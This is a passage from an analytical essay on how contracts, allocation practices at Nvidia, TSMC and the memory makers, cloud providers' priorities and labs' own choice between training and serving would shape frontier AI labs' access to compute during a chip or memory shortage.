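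OpenAI may have binding contracts that it has not disclosed. If it has none, it depends on the memory that Nvidia, Broadcom and its cloud providers have secured. That could still be a lot of memory, since these companies are some of the industry's largest buyers. But if one of them received less than it ordered, OpenAI would have no direct claim on the memory maker.

### When a supplier can deliver less than it promised

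Supply contracts commonly include a force majeure clause, which excuses a party from its obligations while an event outside its control, such as a fire, earthquake, war or government order, prevents it from meeting them. The supplier then usually owes no damages for missed deliveries. Memory makers have not published their clauses, so outsiders cannot tell which events they cover or how the supplier must divide its remaining output among customers.

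If a supply contract has no terms for a shortage and US law applies, the relevant rule is section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales that almost every US state has adopted. It excuses a seller when an event has made delivery impracticable and both sides had assumed no such event would happen. A seller that loses only part of its capacity must divide the rest among its customers in a "fair and reasonable" way and tell each one what to expect.

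The seller has a lot of freedom in deciding how to divide scarce supplies. It may include regular customers who have no contract, and it may set aside supply for its own manufacturing, as Samsung could do with memory for its phones. But under the official comment on the section, a higher market price does not excuse a failure to deliver. When prices have risen and the right division is in doubt, the comment directs the seller to favour contract customers and divide supplies evenly among them, whatever price each one pays. Rich and poor customers with contracts would then take the same percentage cut.

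The supplier in the earlier example makes 50 of the world's 100 units of HBM and loses 20 of them in a fire. If it had committed 70% of its output, or 35 units, the 30 it can still make would not cover its contracts. It would have to cut some of them even though world output had fallen by just 20%.

If the supplier serves contract customers first and cuts them equally, they lose 14% and its other customers lose everything. If it cuts contract customers and regular customers without contracts equally, they all lose 40%. Contract customers of the other two memory makers lose nothing in either case. A large buyer with contracts spread across all three makers, in proportion to their output, would lose 7% under the first method and 20% under the second.

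Section 2-615 may not apply to Samsung or SK Hynix, whose contracts can specify another country's law. The United Nations convention on international sales covers deals between US and Korean companies unless they opt out. It also excuses a seller when an obstacle beyond its control prevents delivery, but it has no rule for dividing the remaining supply. The Korean makers' customers may therefore depend even more on the wording of their contracts.

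Contracts can also fail without an accident. If the market price is 68% above the contract price, a supplier could be tempted to break the contract and sell to someone else. US law normally removes the temptation by making the supplier pay the buyer the difference between the two prices. But if the contract caps damages at, say, 30% of the contract price, the supplier still gains 38% of that price.

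Some supply agreements with small buyers have already failed. Hindustan Times reports that memory suppliers pulled out of their agreements with Framework, an American PC seller, after customers had preordered computers. Framework had to reduce the memory in those computers, cut their prices and apologise to each customer. Its agreements may have been less formal than the new five-year contracts, and a memory maker has far more to lose by breaking a contract with a hyperscaler that has paid a deposit. But no large loss of output has yet tested the new contracts.

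Buyers might also walk away. A customer who has prepaid 30% of the contract price, and would lose that money by leaving, still has to pay the other 70% to stay. If there is no further penalty, leaving saves money once the market price falls more than 30% below the contract price. In a fuller estimate cited by Korea JoongAng Daily, Goldman Sachs calculated that with a 30% prepayment, ordinary DRAM prices over the next two years would have to be 32–51% below the bank's forecasts before Samsung's customers gained by leaving, and 38–54% below for SK Hynix's.

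A fall that large is unlikely during a shortage. But BNP Paribas expects memory supply and demand to come close to balance by mid-2027, a year earlier than it previously forecast. If AI spending dropped at the same time, some customers might leave their contracts and free memory for others. Memory would then be easier for labs to buy, but many of them would have less money.

### Government priority orders

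Governments can put some customers ahead of others whatever the contracts say. The US Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government give an order a priority rating if it considers the order necessary for national defence. A supplier generally has to accept a rated order and deliver it before unrated ones, even if this delays other customers' orders. The act protects the supplier from paying damages for delays caused by complying.

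Frontier labs could gain or lose from such orders. Officials might give priority to chips for a data centre that serves the military, including one that a lab uses, or to chips for weapons and communications equipment. In either case, a lab's ability to pay would have little influence on the result.

The American act gives the US government limited power over memory supply, since it does not directly bind Samsung's or SK Hynix's factories in South Korea. Micron is an American company, but its first new factory in Idaho won't produce wafers until mid-2027, and it expects to need a few more quarters to reach meaningful volumes. For most HBM, the US government would have to rely on diplomatic pressure, much as Germany did in 2021 when it asked Taiwan to help German carmakers.

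### Bidding before the shortage

Buyers now do much of their bidding for memory earlier, when they negotiate contracts. Han (2026) reports in *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* that memory makers had completed much of their negotiation over 2027 capacity by August 2026. In November, some of Samsung's customers were asking for guarantees up to 2031. Buyers competed on price and also offered deposits, longer commitments and financing for factories. Between June and September, Micron's customers raised their pledges by $10 billion.

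In that early round, buyers with more money were better protected, roughly as we would expect under price rationing. A hyperscaler can leave a large deposit with a supplier for several years, which a start-up cannot easily do. Large customers could also negotiate better terms. Lichtenberg reports that Micron's price ceilings exist partly because its biggest customers pushed back against rising prices.

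A lab's wealth on the day of an accident matters less than what it or its suppliers could afford when they signed their supply contracts. If a lab raises $50 billion in 2028, SK Hynix may have nothing to sell before 2030. The lab would have to rent accelerators from a company that already has them, and that company could charge a high price or keep the chips for itself. A lab that secured supply in 2026 could stay well protected through a later funding crisis if it kept up its payments.

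Early bidding also makes it harder to respond to new information. In an open market, a lab that finds a valuable use for a very large training run can raise its bid. Under five-year contracts, the memory may already belong to a company that expected to need it in 2026 and now has a less valuable use for it. The lab can get the memory only if that company agrees to sell or rent it.

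## How chip designers and cloud companies divide scarce accelerators

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so chip designers and cloud companies decide how many new accelerators reach them. These suppliers rarely just sell to the highest bidder. In a shortage, a lab can therefore get more or fewer accelerators than it would have won at auction.

### Who got H100s in 2023

After the release of ChatGPT, demand for Nvidia's H100 far exceeded supply. The most detailed public account of who got the chips is Pascal's *Nvidia H100 GPUs* (2023), a blog post based partly on conversations with cloud executives and AI founders, most of them unnamed. Pascal thought buyers might want a few hundred thousand more H100s, worth at least $15 billion, than they could get.

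According to Pascal, Nvidia set an allocation for each customer but also wanted to know who would use the chips. If Microsoft asked for 10,000 H100s for its general cloud business, they counted against its allocation, but if it wanted them for a start-up that Nvidia was excited about, such as Inflection, Nvidia would generally supply them in addition to the allocation. A start-up that Nvidia favored could therefore bring its cloud provider extra chips without offering a higher price.

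Pascal also speculates that Nvidia gave more chips to cloud companies that were not building rival ones. Amazon and Google already offered their own accelerators, while CoreWeave did not and had Nvidia as an investor. Pascal's estimates were 35,000–40,000 H100s for CoreWeave and about 25,000 for Google Cloud, though the CoreWeave figure counts bookings, not working machines. *Cloud Provider Gets $2.3 Billion Debt Using NVIDIA's H100 as Collateral* (Shilov, 2023) also attributes CoreWeave's chip supply to its relationship with Nvidia. CoreWeave borrowed the $2.3 billion against its H100s, partly to buy more Nvidia chips, so an early allocation could help a company pay for the next one.

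Pascal writes that customers also got more chips if they placed bigger orders, paid more up front and looked unlikely to default. Nvidia was raising its prices somewhat, but not enough to balance supply and demand. DeepLearning.AI's *GPU Shortage Intensifies* reports that an H100 cost about $33,000 at retail and $40,000–51,000 second-hand on eBay, or 21–55% more. Few H100s are sold on eBay, so the gap is only a rough sign of how much more Nvidia could have charged.

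The companies Nvidia favoured when allocating chips did not always become leading labs. Inflection expected to have 22,000 H100s running by the end of 2023, almost as many as Pascal's estimate for Google's entire cloud business. Two years later, it was not among the five American developers that Epoch AI considers to have the most compute.

### How Nvidia and TSMC describe allocation now

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in February 2024 that "we allocate fairly", as Fortune (2024) reported. In Dwarkesh Patel's *Jensen Huang*, a podcast interview from April 2026, he said that Nvidia collects forecasts from its customers, but only a purchase order secures a place in the queue. He said Nvidia then fills orders in sequence, except that it may skip a customer whose data centre isn't ready, and that it never sells to the highest bidder.

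Huang also denied that Nvidia distributes its chips to keep small cloud companies in business. In the same interview, he said that without Nvidia's support CoreWeave would not exist, and Nebius and Nscale would not be where they are today. He may have meant investment rather than priority for chips, so the statements don't necessarily conflict. Huang has an obvious interest in appearing neutral, and Pascal's sources had an interest in explaining why others got more chips than they did.

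If Huang's description is accurate, a shortage mainly makes customers wait longer. Suppose Nvidia plans to ship 100 chips every quarter and output falls to 80 for one quarter. The 20 unfilled orders go to the front of the queue, and everyone behind them waits an extra fifth of a quarter, or less than three weeks. If output stays at 80, the delay keeps growing, and an order due at the end of the first year arrives a quarter late.

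A lab can shorten this wait by spending money before the shortage to help its cloud provider order chips sooner and finish its data centres on time, but not by offering Nvidia more money during the shortage. Having a data centre ready may help less in a severe shortage, because many customers will have finished buildings but no chips to put in them.

In the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that capacity was tight but that the company did not pick and choose among its customers. A month earlier, Chiam and colleagues had called TSMC a "kingmaker" and said that AI customers were getting clear priority over consumer electronics for 3-nanometre wafers. They say this is because AI chips are larger and sell for more, they account for most of TSMC's growth, and the labs' long-term commitments to buy compute make future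 demand easier to predict.

AI labs have some influence over TSMC even when they don't bid for its capacity directly. TSMC (2026) told investors in July that it plans capacity with its customers and with those customers' own customers, who are mainly cloud companies. Developing a new process and bringing it to high-volume production takes more than five years. A lab that signs a long contract with a cloud company can therefore affect TSMC's plans well before anyone orders the wafers.

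TSMC's choices may matter more if packaging becomes the bottleneck again. Huang said in April that packaging supply was in fairly good shape, but by July Wei was saying it was tight enough to limit his customers' growth. Wei welcomed Intel's competing EMIB packaging because it would relieve some of the demand on TSMC.

Price plays a small part in how TSMC divides its capacity. Sims, in *TSMC plans up to 10% price increases on advanced and mature nodes*, cites a July 2026 Nikkei report that TSMC would raise prices for its advanced processes by 5–10% in 2027. Orders beyond a customer's original projection might cost another 10–15%. UDN's *台積電傳明年又要漲價10% 部分先進製程可能上調更多* says this surcharge would apply to extra orders of high-performance computing chips, a category that includes accelerators.

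An accelerator designer that needs more wafers than it forecast would then pay 15–25% above 2026 prices for them. In the earlier base example, a 20% shortage raised the price of every accelerator by 32%. TSMC's increase is smaller and applies only to wafers, which are one part of an accelerator's cost, so it would discourage few AI buyers.

### Why a seller might charge less than it could

A company that expects to deal with the same customers for decades can lose money by raising prices during a shortage. For example, if a chip costs $40 to make and normally sells for $100, the seller could charge $130 during a year-long shortage and still sell every chip, earning an extra $30 per chip. But if customers resented the increase and bought 15% fewer chips in each of the next four years, the seller would lose $9 of profit a year for every chip it used to sell, or $36 in total.

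Huang and Wei both give reasons of this kind. Huang called selling to the highest bidder "a bad business practice" and said he wanted customers to be able to rely on a quoted price. UDN reports that Wei said TSMC's customers trust it and could not bear a sudden fourfold or fivefold price increase. He joked that he envied the memory makers' gross margins of up to 86% but would be satisfied with 68%. TheStreet's *TSMC CEO sends blunt message to memory chip rivals* (2026) contrasts his restraint with a roughly 90% rise in DRAM prices in the first quarter of 2026.

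The product may explain the difference. A designer spends years fitting a chip to one of TSMC's processes, and many AI developers write software for Nvidia's chips, so these suppliers depend on customers' long-term plans. Ordinary memory is more standardised, and its buyers are used to prices that rise and fall. This reason for restraint weakens if a shortage looks likely to last, because other buyers will take whatever an angry customer refuses.

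Nvidia may also want to avoid depending on a few very large buyers. Four data-centre customers accounted for nearly half of its revenue in one quarter of 2024, according to another Fortune article (2024). Google and Amazon buy Nvidia's chips but also develop their own. If Nvidia held an auction, such companies could outbid most smaller cloud providers and later use their size to demand lower prices. By selling to CoreWeave at the ordinary price, Nvidia keeps a customer that has no chip of its own. Labs can still benefit, since CoreWeave rents to both OpenAI and Anthropic.

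Customers who expect unfair treatment may also order more than they need. If Nvidia cut every order by 20%, a customer that wanted 100 chips could order 125. If every customer did the same, Nvidia would have to cut orders by 36%, and nobody would be better off. Nvidia needs customers to trust its allocation because they may otherwise over-order or turn to AMD, according to Fortune's February article. A queue of firm purchase orders reduces this problem because customers have to pay for what they order.

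Antitrust law gives Nvidia another reason for caution. The February article cites a Reuters figure that put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at over 80%. US law generally lets a dominant company charge whatever price it can get, but punishing customers for buying from rivals can be illegal. EU law can also forbid a dominant company from charging unfair prices or treating similar customers differently. A queue is easier to defend in court than a ranking of customers by who else they buy from. It is hard to tell how much this affects Nvidia's decisions.

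When sellers hold prices down, labs save money but lose the chance to outbid others. In the base example, an auction would leave the labs with 8% fewer chips than planned and a bill 21% higher. If Nvidia instead cut every order equally at the old price, the labs would get 20% fewer chips and spend 20% less. They could use the savings to rent machines from other companies, though rental prices respond to demand. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that H100 rents rose 40% during a run on GPUs at cloud companies in early 2026.

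### Nvidia's better terms for memory

Chip designers pay different prices for memory. According to Tom's Hardware, SemiAnalysis found that Nvidia pays much less for DRAM than the hyperscalers or the wider market, and calls this "Very Very Preferred" pricing. AMD gets no such discount, and its accelerators generally contain more memory than Nvidia's, so SemiAnalysis considers AMD "structurally more exposed" to rising memory prices.

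Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the parts for an Nvidia accelerator and an AMD accelerator each cost $10,000, including $5,000 of memory for Nvidia and $6,000 for AMD. If memory prices rise 25% for Nvidia and 50% for AMD, Nvidia's parts cost 12.5% more and AMD's cost 30% more. AMD would have to raise its price, accept a lower profit or make fewer chips. A lab planning its next cluster around AMD accelerators could lose more than one using Nvidia's.

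Nvidia's discount reflects its huge purchases, which also give suppliers a reason to keep it happy, but it doesn't prove that Nvidia would get its memory first after an accident. Dwarkesh Patel said in the April interview that Nvidia's latest filings showed almost $100 billion of purchase commitments for wafers, memory and packaging, and that SemiAnalysis had reported the figure would reach $250 billion.

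Labs may not receive much of the savings. SemiAnalysis expected the price of Nvidia's B200 to rise by up to 20% during 2026, largely because of memory. If the increase applies only to new orders, it is compatible with Huang's promise to honour quoted prices.

The hyperscalers' higher memory costs could also affect Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, which Anthropic relies on. Google and Amazon can afford the difference more easily than AMD because they have large profits from other businesses.

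### How cloud companies divide what they receive

A cloud company that gets fewer accelerators than it ordered has to divide them between outside customers and its own products. Google and Meta also have to decide how many to give their own AI labs.

According to Epoch AI, Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. That half serves outside customers, including Anthropic, but also runs Google's own Gemini models for businesses. The other half goes to DeepMind and to uses such as recommendation systems. Outside estimates put Meta's split between frontier AI and recommendation systems at roughly 50-50 in mid-2025.

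Epoch's estimates imply that DeepMind used about 40% of Google's working compute at the end of 2025, including compute for serving Gemini. The table shows what could happen if each parent company planned to divide its new chips in the same proportions but received 20% fewer than expected.

| Lab | Lab's planned share | Loss for other uses if the lab comes first | Lab's loss if it comes last | Lab's pass-through if it comes last |
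|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 40% | 33% | 50% | 2.5 |
| Meta's AI lab | 50% | 40% | 40% | 2 |

If the parent company puts its lab first, the lab's pass-through is zero. The lab doesn't need extra cash or have to win an auction. But the parent gives up whatever the other uses would have earned. Google would have to turn away cloud customers, some of whom have contracts, and Meta would have to limit the systems that choose its advertisements.

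Priorities can also change quickly. In late 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised the company's AI lab "industry-leading levels of compute", and Epoch AI thinks the lab may since have come to receive well over half of Meta's compute. A fall in advertising revenue could lead Meta to reduce that share.

Microsoft seems to have put OpenAI ahead of its own staff when allocating GPUs. In 2023, an anonymous source told Pascal that Microsoft employees had to queue for GPUs, probably because OpenAI was using so many. Pascal also reported that most of Microsoft's H100s were going to OpenAI. Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI and was building products on its models, so it had good reasons to accept the inconvenience.

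### When the landlord is also a rival

A cloud company might keep chips from a lab that competes with its own. Google rents TPUs to Anthropic even though DeepMind, Google's own lab, develops rival models. Meta, which also has its own lab, has so far decided not to supply Anthropic.

Owning part of the rival makes this less attractive. Leaving contracts aside, a cloud company gains by withholding chips only if

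benefit to its own lab > lost rent + its stake × fall in the rival's value.

Suppose a cloud company would lose $1 billion in rent by withholding chips from a rival AI lab, and the rival's value would fall by $5 billion. Without a stake in the rival, the company would withhold the chips if its own lab gained more than $1 billion from them. With a 10% stake, it would also lose $500 million on its shares, so the gain would have to exceed $1.5 billion. Google and Amazon both own shares in Anthropic, but a small stake won't stop a cloud company from withholding chips when the strategic advantage is large.

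Cloud companies also earn money by selling access to the labs' models on their own services. Epoch AI estimates that the compute Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for this purpose may equal about 25% of OpenAI's own compute, and at most 50%. Its estimate for Anthropic and its cloud partners is also about 25%. A cloud company that gave a lab too little training compute could end up with a worse model to sell. But it controls the machines that run the models for its own customers, and could keep them doing so when the lab would rather use them for training.

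Nvidia has similar ties to the labs. It has reportedly invested up to $30 billion in OpenAI and $10 billion in Anthropic. Huang told Dwarkesh Patel that Nvidia tries to invest in all the leading model developers rather than pick winners. Its stakes might give it a reason to favour frontier labs over other buyers, but less reason to favour one lab over another.

Contracts for reserved capacity offer more direct protection, because a cloud company that gives the machines to someone else may owe damages. These contracts are most useful for machines that already exist. A lab that plans to quadruple its compute in a year starts with a quarter of the compute it expects to have at the end. If its cloud providers deliver 20% fewer new machines than planned, it ends the year 15% short. If they put it behind other customers and deliver 40% fewer, it ends the year 30% short, even though it keeps every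 machine it was already using.

### Which labs come out ahead

Allocation probably weakens but doesn't remove the protection that labs renting compute get from being able to pay more. These labs cannot buy a better place in Nvidia's queue, but their cloud providers order early and in large quantities, and most sellers in the chain have some reason to prefer a frontier lab to an ordinary customer. Their pass-through on new chips would probably be between 0.4, the value in the base example, and 1. Anthropic also benefits from using chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. If one supplier runs short, Anthropic can ask the others for more, as long as they are not short of the same memory or packaging.

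DeepMind could have the strongest protection of any lab. Google designs the TPU, owns the data centres and can give DeepMind priority at short notice. Google still depends on TSMC and the memory makers, and much of its cloud capacity is already committed to customers. But most of its compute is outside DeepMind, so it could cover a 20% shortfall without reducing the lab's compute. Meta's lab has less compute to draw on within its own company. Meta buys many of its accelerators from Nvidia and has signed large rental deals with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, so it faces some of the same risks as OpenAI.

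SpaceXAI runs mostly on its own data centres, so a cloud provider cannot reassign its existing machines to another customer. It still has to wait for new Nvidia chips like any other buyer. Nvidia may supply customers with finished data centres first, which could help SpaceXAI because it builds quickly. In 2024 it brought a cluster of 100,000 H100s online in about three months. But it has leased all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, and in a shortage it could not take those machines back for its own training run unless the lease allowed it.

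## Whether a lab short of compute cuts training or service to users

The argument's last premise is that a lab that receives fewer accelerators than it wants will put its largest training run first and cut its other work. It can usually do this because even a very large run takes a modest part of the lab's compute for the year. But the same chips could serve paying users, and the revenue a lab gives up by training on them has risen steeply.

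### How the labs divide their compute

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference, according to Epoch AI. These figures are rough because they come from press reports about documents OpenAI gave investors in September 2024, and so include forecasts for the last quarter. Epoch also had to guess how many years one research item covered. The figures presumably exclude the cost of the machines Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in its own products.

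Epoch AI thinks inference caught up in 2025, making the two uses roughly equal. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reports that OpenAI's inference costs quadrupled that year. That would put them at about $7 billion, or 44% of its $16.3 billion cloud bill, which fits Epoch's estimate fairly well. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026) puts research and development at $19 billion, but that category normally includes salaries, so it is little help in working out how compute was divided.

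OpenAI planned to favour training again in 2026. The Decoder reports a forecast of $32 billion for training, which is about 64% of the $50 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on compute. The ratio is approximate because the two numbers come from different disclosures. But the company's forecast through 2030 has a similar ratio, with training taking nearly $440 billion of the $665 billion for training and running models.

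Anthropic's figures for 2026 are better because they come from its filing for a stock market listing. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) uses the filing to estimate how the company divided its compute spending. In the table, the cost of serving users includes free access to Claude, Anthropic's model.

| Lab and period | Research, training and internal use | Serving users |
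|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 74% | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half |
| OpenAI, 2026 (forecast) | 64% | 36% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | at least 51% | at most 49% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least 66% | at most 34% |

Anthropic's spending on research, training and internal use grew about fivefold in a year, while its spending on serving paying customers grew 2.3-fold. According to the filing, customers wanted more compute than the company had over the same period. Anthropic turned away paying customers while giving two thirds of its compute to other work, which is the best available evidence that labs put research ahead of sales.

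It is still only partial evidence. Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold while its serving costs rose 2.3-fold, so it needed much less compute for each dollar of sales, and serving's falling share doesn't prove that the company held serving back. The research category also includes some inference, because Anthropic's own staff use Claude. The company's finance chief said in an interview that this internal compute could bring in billions of dollars more revenue if employees stopped using the models, according to Podcast Digest's summary, *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently doubled about every month.

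### How much the largest run takes

AI developers spend most of their research compute on work other than final runs, the training runs that produce finished models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, or about $500 million. The rest went to models that OpenAI never released, experiments at various scales, testing ideas and generating training data. Two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent 22.6% and 12.3% on final runs. These percentages cover all the models each company released, so the largest single run took a smaller share.

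OpenAI's largest training run of that period was probably for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that it used 40,000–100,000 H100s for 90–165 days, at $1.50–$3 per chip-hour. Values near the middle of those ranges give a cost of roughly $400 million, or about 6% of OpenAI's total compute spending in 2024.

While it lasted, though, the GPT-4.5 training run took a much larger part of OpenAI's fleet. Epoch AI thinks it ran from May to September 2024, and its estimates of OpenAI's compute at the start and end of that year imply around 200,000 H100-equivalents in between. The run would then have occupied between a fifth and a half of them. A lab planning a run that large needs the chips together and at the right time, so one late cluster can delay the run even if the lab's compute for the year is close to plan. The constraint has since loosened for runs of that size, because 100,000 H100s would have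 been less than 6% of OpenAI's compute by the end of 2025.

Shares of spending also understate the final run's share of computation. Denain and Wu point out that experiments leave chips idle more often, because of failed jobs, debugging and gaps between runs. If final runs used their chips twice as efficiently as other research did, they would have accounted for 17.5% of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 instead of 9.6%.

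### What it costs to keep the run whole

Suppose a lab plans to use 10% of its compute for the year on its largest run, but ends up with 8% less compute than planned. To keep the run at full size, the lab has to fit everything else into 82% of the planned total instead of 90%, a cut of about 9%. An 18% shortfall would require a 20% cut. In general, if the run takes a share *r* of planned compute and the total falls short by a fraction *L*, everything else must shrink by a fraction *L*/(1 − *r*).

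A 9% cut seems bearable if every other use shares it, but a lab may also want to protect some of those uses. The table shows what happens to the remaining uses when total compute falls by 8% and the run keeps its 10%. The first split of compute resembles OpenAI's in 2025, and the second resembles Anthropic's in the first half of 2026.

| Planned division | Cut if all other uses share it | Cut to other research if serving is protected | Cut to serving if other research is protected |
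|---|---|---|---|
| 50% serving, 40% other research | 9% | 20% | 16% |
| 34% serving, 56% other research | 9% | 14% | 24% |

A lab that serves many users and won't reduce their service has to cut its experiments by a fifth, which would slow its search for better methods.

Some serving compute is also hard to switch to training. A lab may be unable to reassign the machines that cloud companies use to sell access to its models. Epoch AI more recently estimated that these made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. A large conventional training run needs thousands of chips joined by a fast network, so a lab can't assemble one from small groups of serving machines in different places.

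The lab can instead train for longer. A run planned for 100,000 chips over 100 days takes 125 days on 80,000 chips and does the same amount of computation. Frontier training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, which also argues that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. A lab that starts later can use better chips and methods, so a very long run risks being out of date when it finishes. If the trend continues, runs will reach nine months around 2027, with a 90% range of 2025 to 2029, and labs will then have little room to lengthen them further.

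### Lead times and the choice of run size

Labs can also let their largest run grow faster than their total compute, at least for a while, as Epoch AI points out in an analysis of lead times (the waits between planning a project and putting it to use). A lab can rent up to about $30 million worth of GPUs almost immediately. Buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year, building a data centre takes one to two years, and building a leading-edge chip factory takes four to five. Epoch estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of waiting. On that estimate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035, instead of around 2030 as past growth would imply.

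These waits slow the growth of a lab's total compute more directly than the growth of its training runs. Epoch AI thought labs could keep expanding training compute fivefold a year for another one to two years by giving training a larger share of their total compute. It based this estimate on OpenAI's spending in mid-2025, so the period would end in 2026 or 2027.

A lab short of compute can't keep its largest training run on schedule for long by cutting everything else, because the run takes a growing share of the lab's compute. Suppose a lab plans to quadruple its compute in a year while its largest run grows fivefold. If the run takes 10% of the lab's compute at the start, it would take 12.5% a year later. If a shortage lets the lab's compute only triple, the run needs 16.7% to stay on schedule. The lab then has 25% less compute than planned, and 29% less for everything except the run.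 A second year like this would raise the run's share to 28%.

Labs don't always want a larger training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less compute than GPT-4.5, even though the company's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

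Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI had found a way to improve its models with less compute. Developers first pre-train a model on a large body of text, then post-train it to do particular kinds of work. Most models used to get about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training. From September 2024, new methods for training models to reason made extra post-training so productive that a developer could get the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute, though Epoch stresses that this figure is rough.

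OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because rivals were winning customers, and also lacked the compute for the necessary experiments. The second reason weakens the case for protecting a large run by cutting everything else, because a lab learns from experiments how to use such a run well. Without them, it may have enough chips for the run but lack the methods that would justify it.

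GPT-5 also makes it harder to infer the effect of a shortage from the size of the largest run. If that run shrinks during a shortage, the lab may have run out of chips or found a better use for them. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because the new methods would soon need large amounts of compute too.

### What a training run costs in lost sales

Every chip in a training run is one that a lab could use to serve customers. Anthropic earned about $1.14 in revenue for each dollar it spent serving paying customers in the first half of 2025, and about $6.80 a year later. At those averages, using the compute from a $400 million training run to serve customers instead would have brought in about $460 million of revenue in 2025 and $2.7 billion in 2026.

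The true loss is probably smaller, because the customers Anthropic turned away may have been less willing to pay than those it served, and part of its revenue goes to the cloud companies that resell its models. Still, it is clear enough that training costs labs sales, and a supply shock would raise the cost of each hour of training if labs could charge more for scarce compute.

Revenue from users also helps pay for future chips. A lab that cuts service to protect a training run may have less money to bid for chips a few months later, and investors may be less willing to make up the difference. In the earlier examples, a lab with a fixed budget lost 18% of its planned chips in a 20% shortage, compared with 8% for a lab that could increase its spending.

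Customers who can't get service may leave for good. The software blogger Alderson argues that users can easily switch between Claude, OpenAI's models, Google's Gemini and open-weight models. The lab's loss would be large if those customers had been about to spend more. The Indian Express reports that spending by a group of Anthropic customers rose about ninefold in the year to September 2026, even after allowing for those who had left.

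How a lab weighs these losses depends on what it expects from its next model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab could earn $5 billion in profit this year by selling a training run's compute to users, and that next year's market will be worth $100 billion in profit. The lab should train if it expects the new model to add more than five percentage points to its share of that market. If it expects to gain only two points, it should serve users and train a smaller model.

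A lab can also delay a run, but this is worthwhile only if compute will be less scarce later. A lab that expects a factory to be back in production within six months can sell its compute now at a high price and start the run afterwards. If the shortage will last for years, the lab will give up just as much revenue by training next year, and waiting only gives rivals more time. A brief shock could therefore lead a lab to postpone its largest run even if it would not cancel it.

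In thezvi's reading of Anthropic's listing documents, the company's core plan is for AI systems to help build their successors, and it claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Anthropic has reasons to present research spending to investors as unavoidable, but its division of compute fits the claim.

Anthropic's revenue grew more slowly in the third quarter of 2026 than before (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). thezvi attributes part of the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals' models, though he also mentions claims that customers use AI less at that time of year. This is some evidence that a weaker model can quickly hurt revenue, so even a lab that cares only about next year's revenue has a reason to keep training.

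Competition can also lead a lab to choose a smaller training run. OpenAI seems to have trained GPT-5 on less compute partly to release it sooner. A lab that depends on its next model to keep its market share will protect whatever makes that model good and lets it ship early, which may be its experiments or its post-training data.

### What the labs did in 2026

Service to users visibly suffered in the tight compute market of 2026. Alderson describes a bad week at Anthropic in March, when claude.ai had been available 98.92% of the time over the preceding 30 days, or nearly eight hours of disruption. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning for its Opus 4.6 model, disabled suggested prompts and temporarily removed three older models from Claude Code, its programming tool. According to Alderson, the company said it made these changes to free compute, and some of its staff blamed growth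 that had been hard to forecast.

These measures show that Anthropic chose to make its product somewhat worse rather than cut something else that week, but not that it was protecting a training run. The measures freed compute at least partly for other customers, and Alderson allows that a sudden wave of people switching from ChatGPT may have caused the problems.

OpenAI went further and withdrew Sora, its video generator. Albergotti (2026), in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, writes that OpenAI did so to reallocate compute. He doesn't break down where the chips went, and OpenAI could have used them either to train models or to serve ChatGPT. Several frontier labs also told him they feared they had bought too little compute, because they had either underestimated demand or failed to secure power, chips or data centres.

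The labs also paid more to avoid cutting anything. OpenAI bought expensive capacity at short notice in 2025 when demand exceeded its forecasts. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's adjusted gross margin fell from 40% to 33%, against a target of 46%. Anthropic did the same on a larger scale a year later. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that Anthropic secured $5 billion of compute through short-term deals, equal to about half its compute and infrastructure costs for the quarter. The company said this capacity was much more expensive than what it bought under multi-year contracts and was the main reason for its $567 million operating loss, which followed a profit the quarter before.

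Short-term capacity might be hard to find after a factory fire, because owners could not easily replace the machines they rented out. A lab that had relied on short-term rentals to avoid choosing between training and service would then have to choose. OpenAI has prepared for this to some extent. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was spending almost $100 billion on backup data-centre capacity for unforeseen demand from products and research, though this capacity is useless without chips.

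Neither company seems to have relied mainly on higher prices to limit demand. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic says that its Opus 5.5 model, released in September 2026, cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, and that Fable 5.1 cut the cost of typical workloads by about 25% compared with Fable 5. Both reductions combined lower prices with greater efficiency. Podcast Digest's summary also says that Anthropic deliberately avoided using its pricing power to maximise short-term margins. A lab that keeps prices low while short of compute has to limit use in other ways. Alderson expected labs to set tighter usage limits at busy times and more generous ones when machines would otherwise sit idle.

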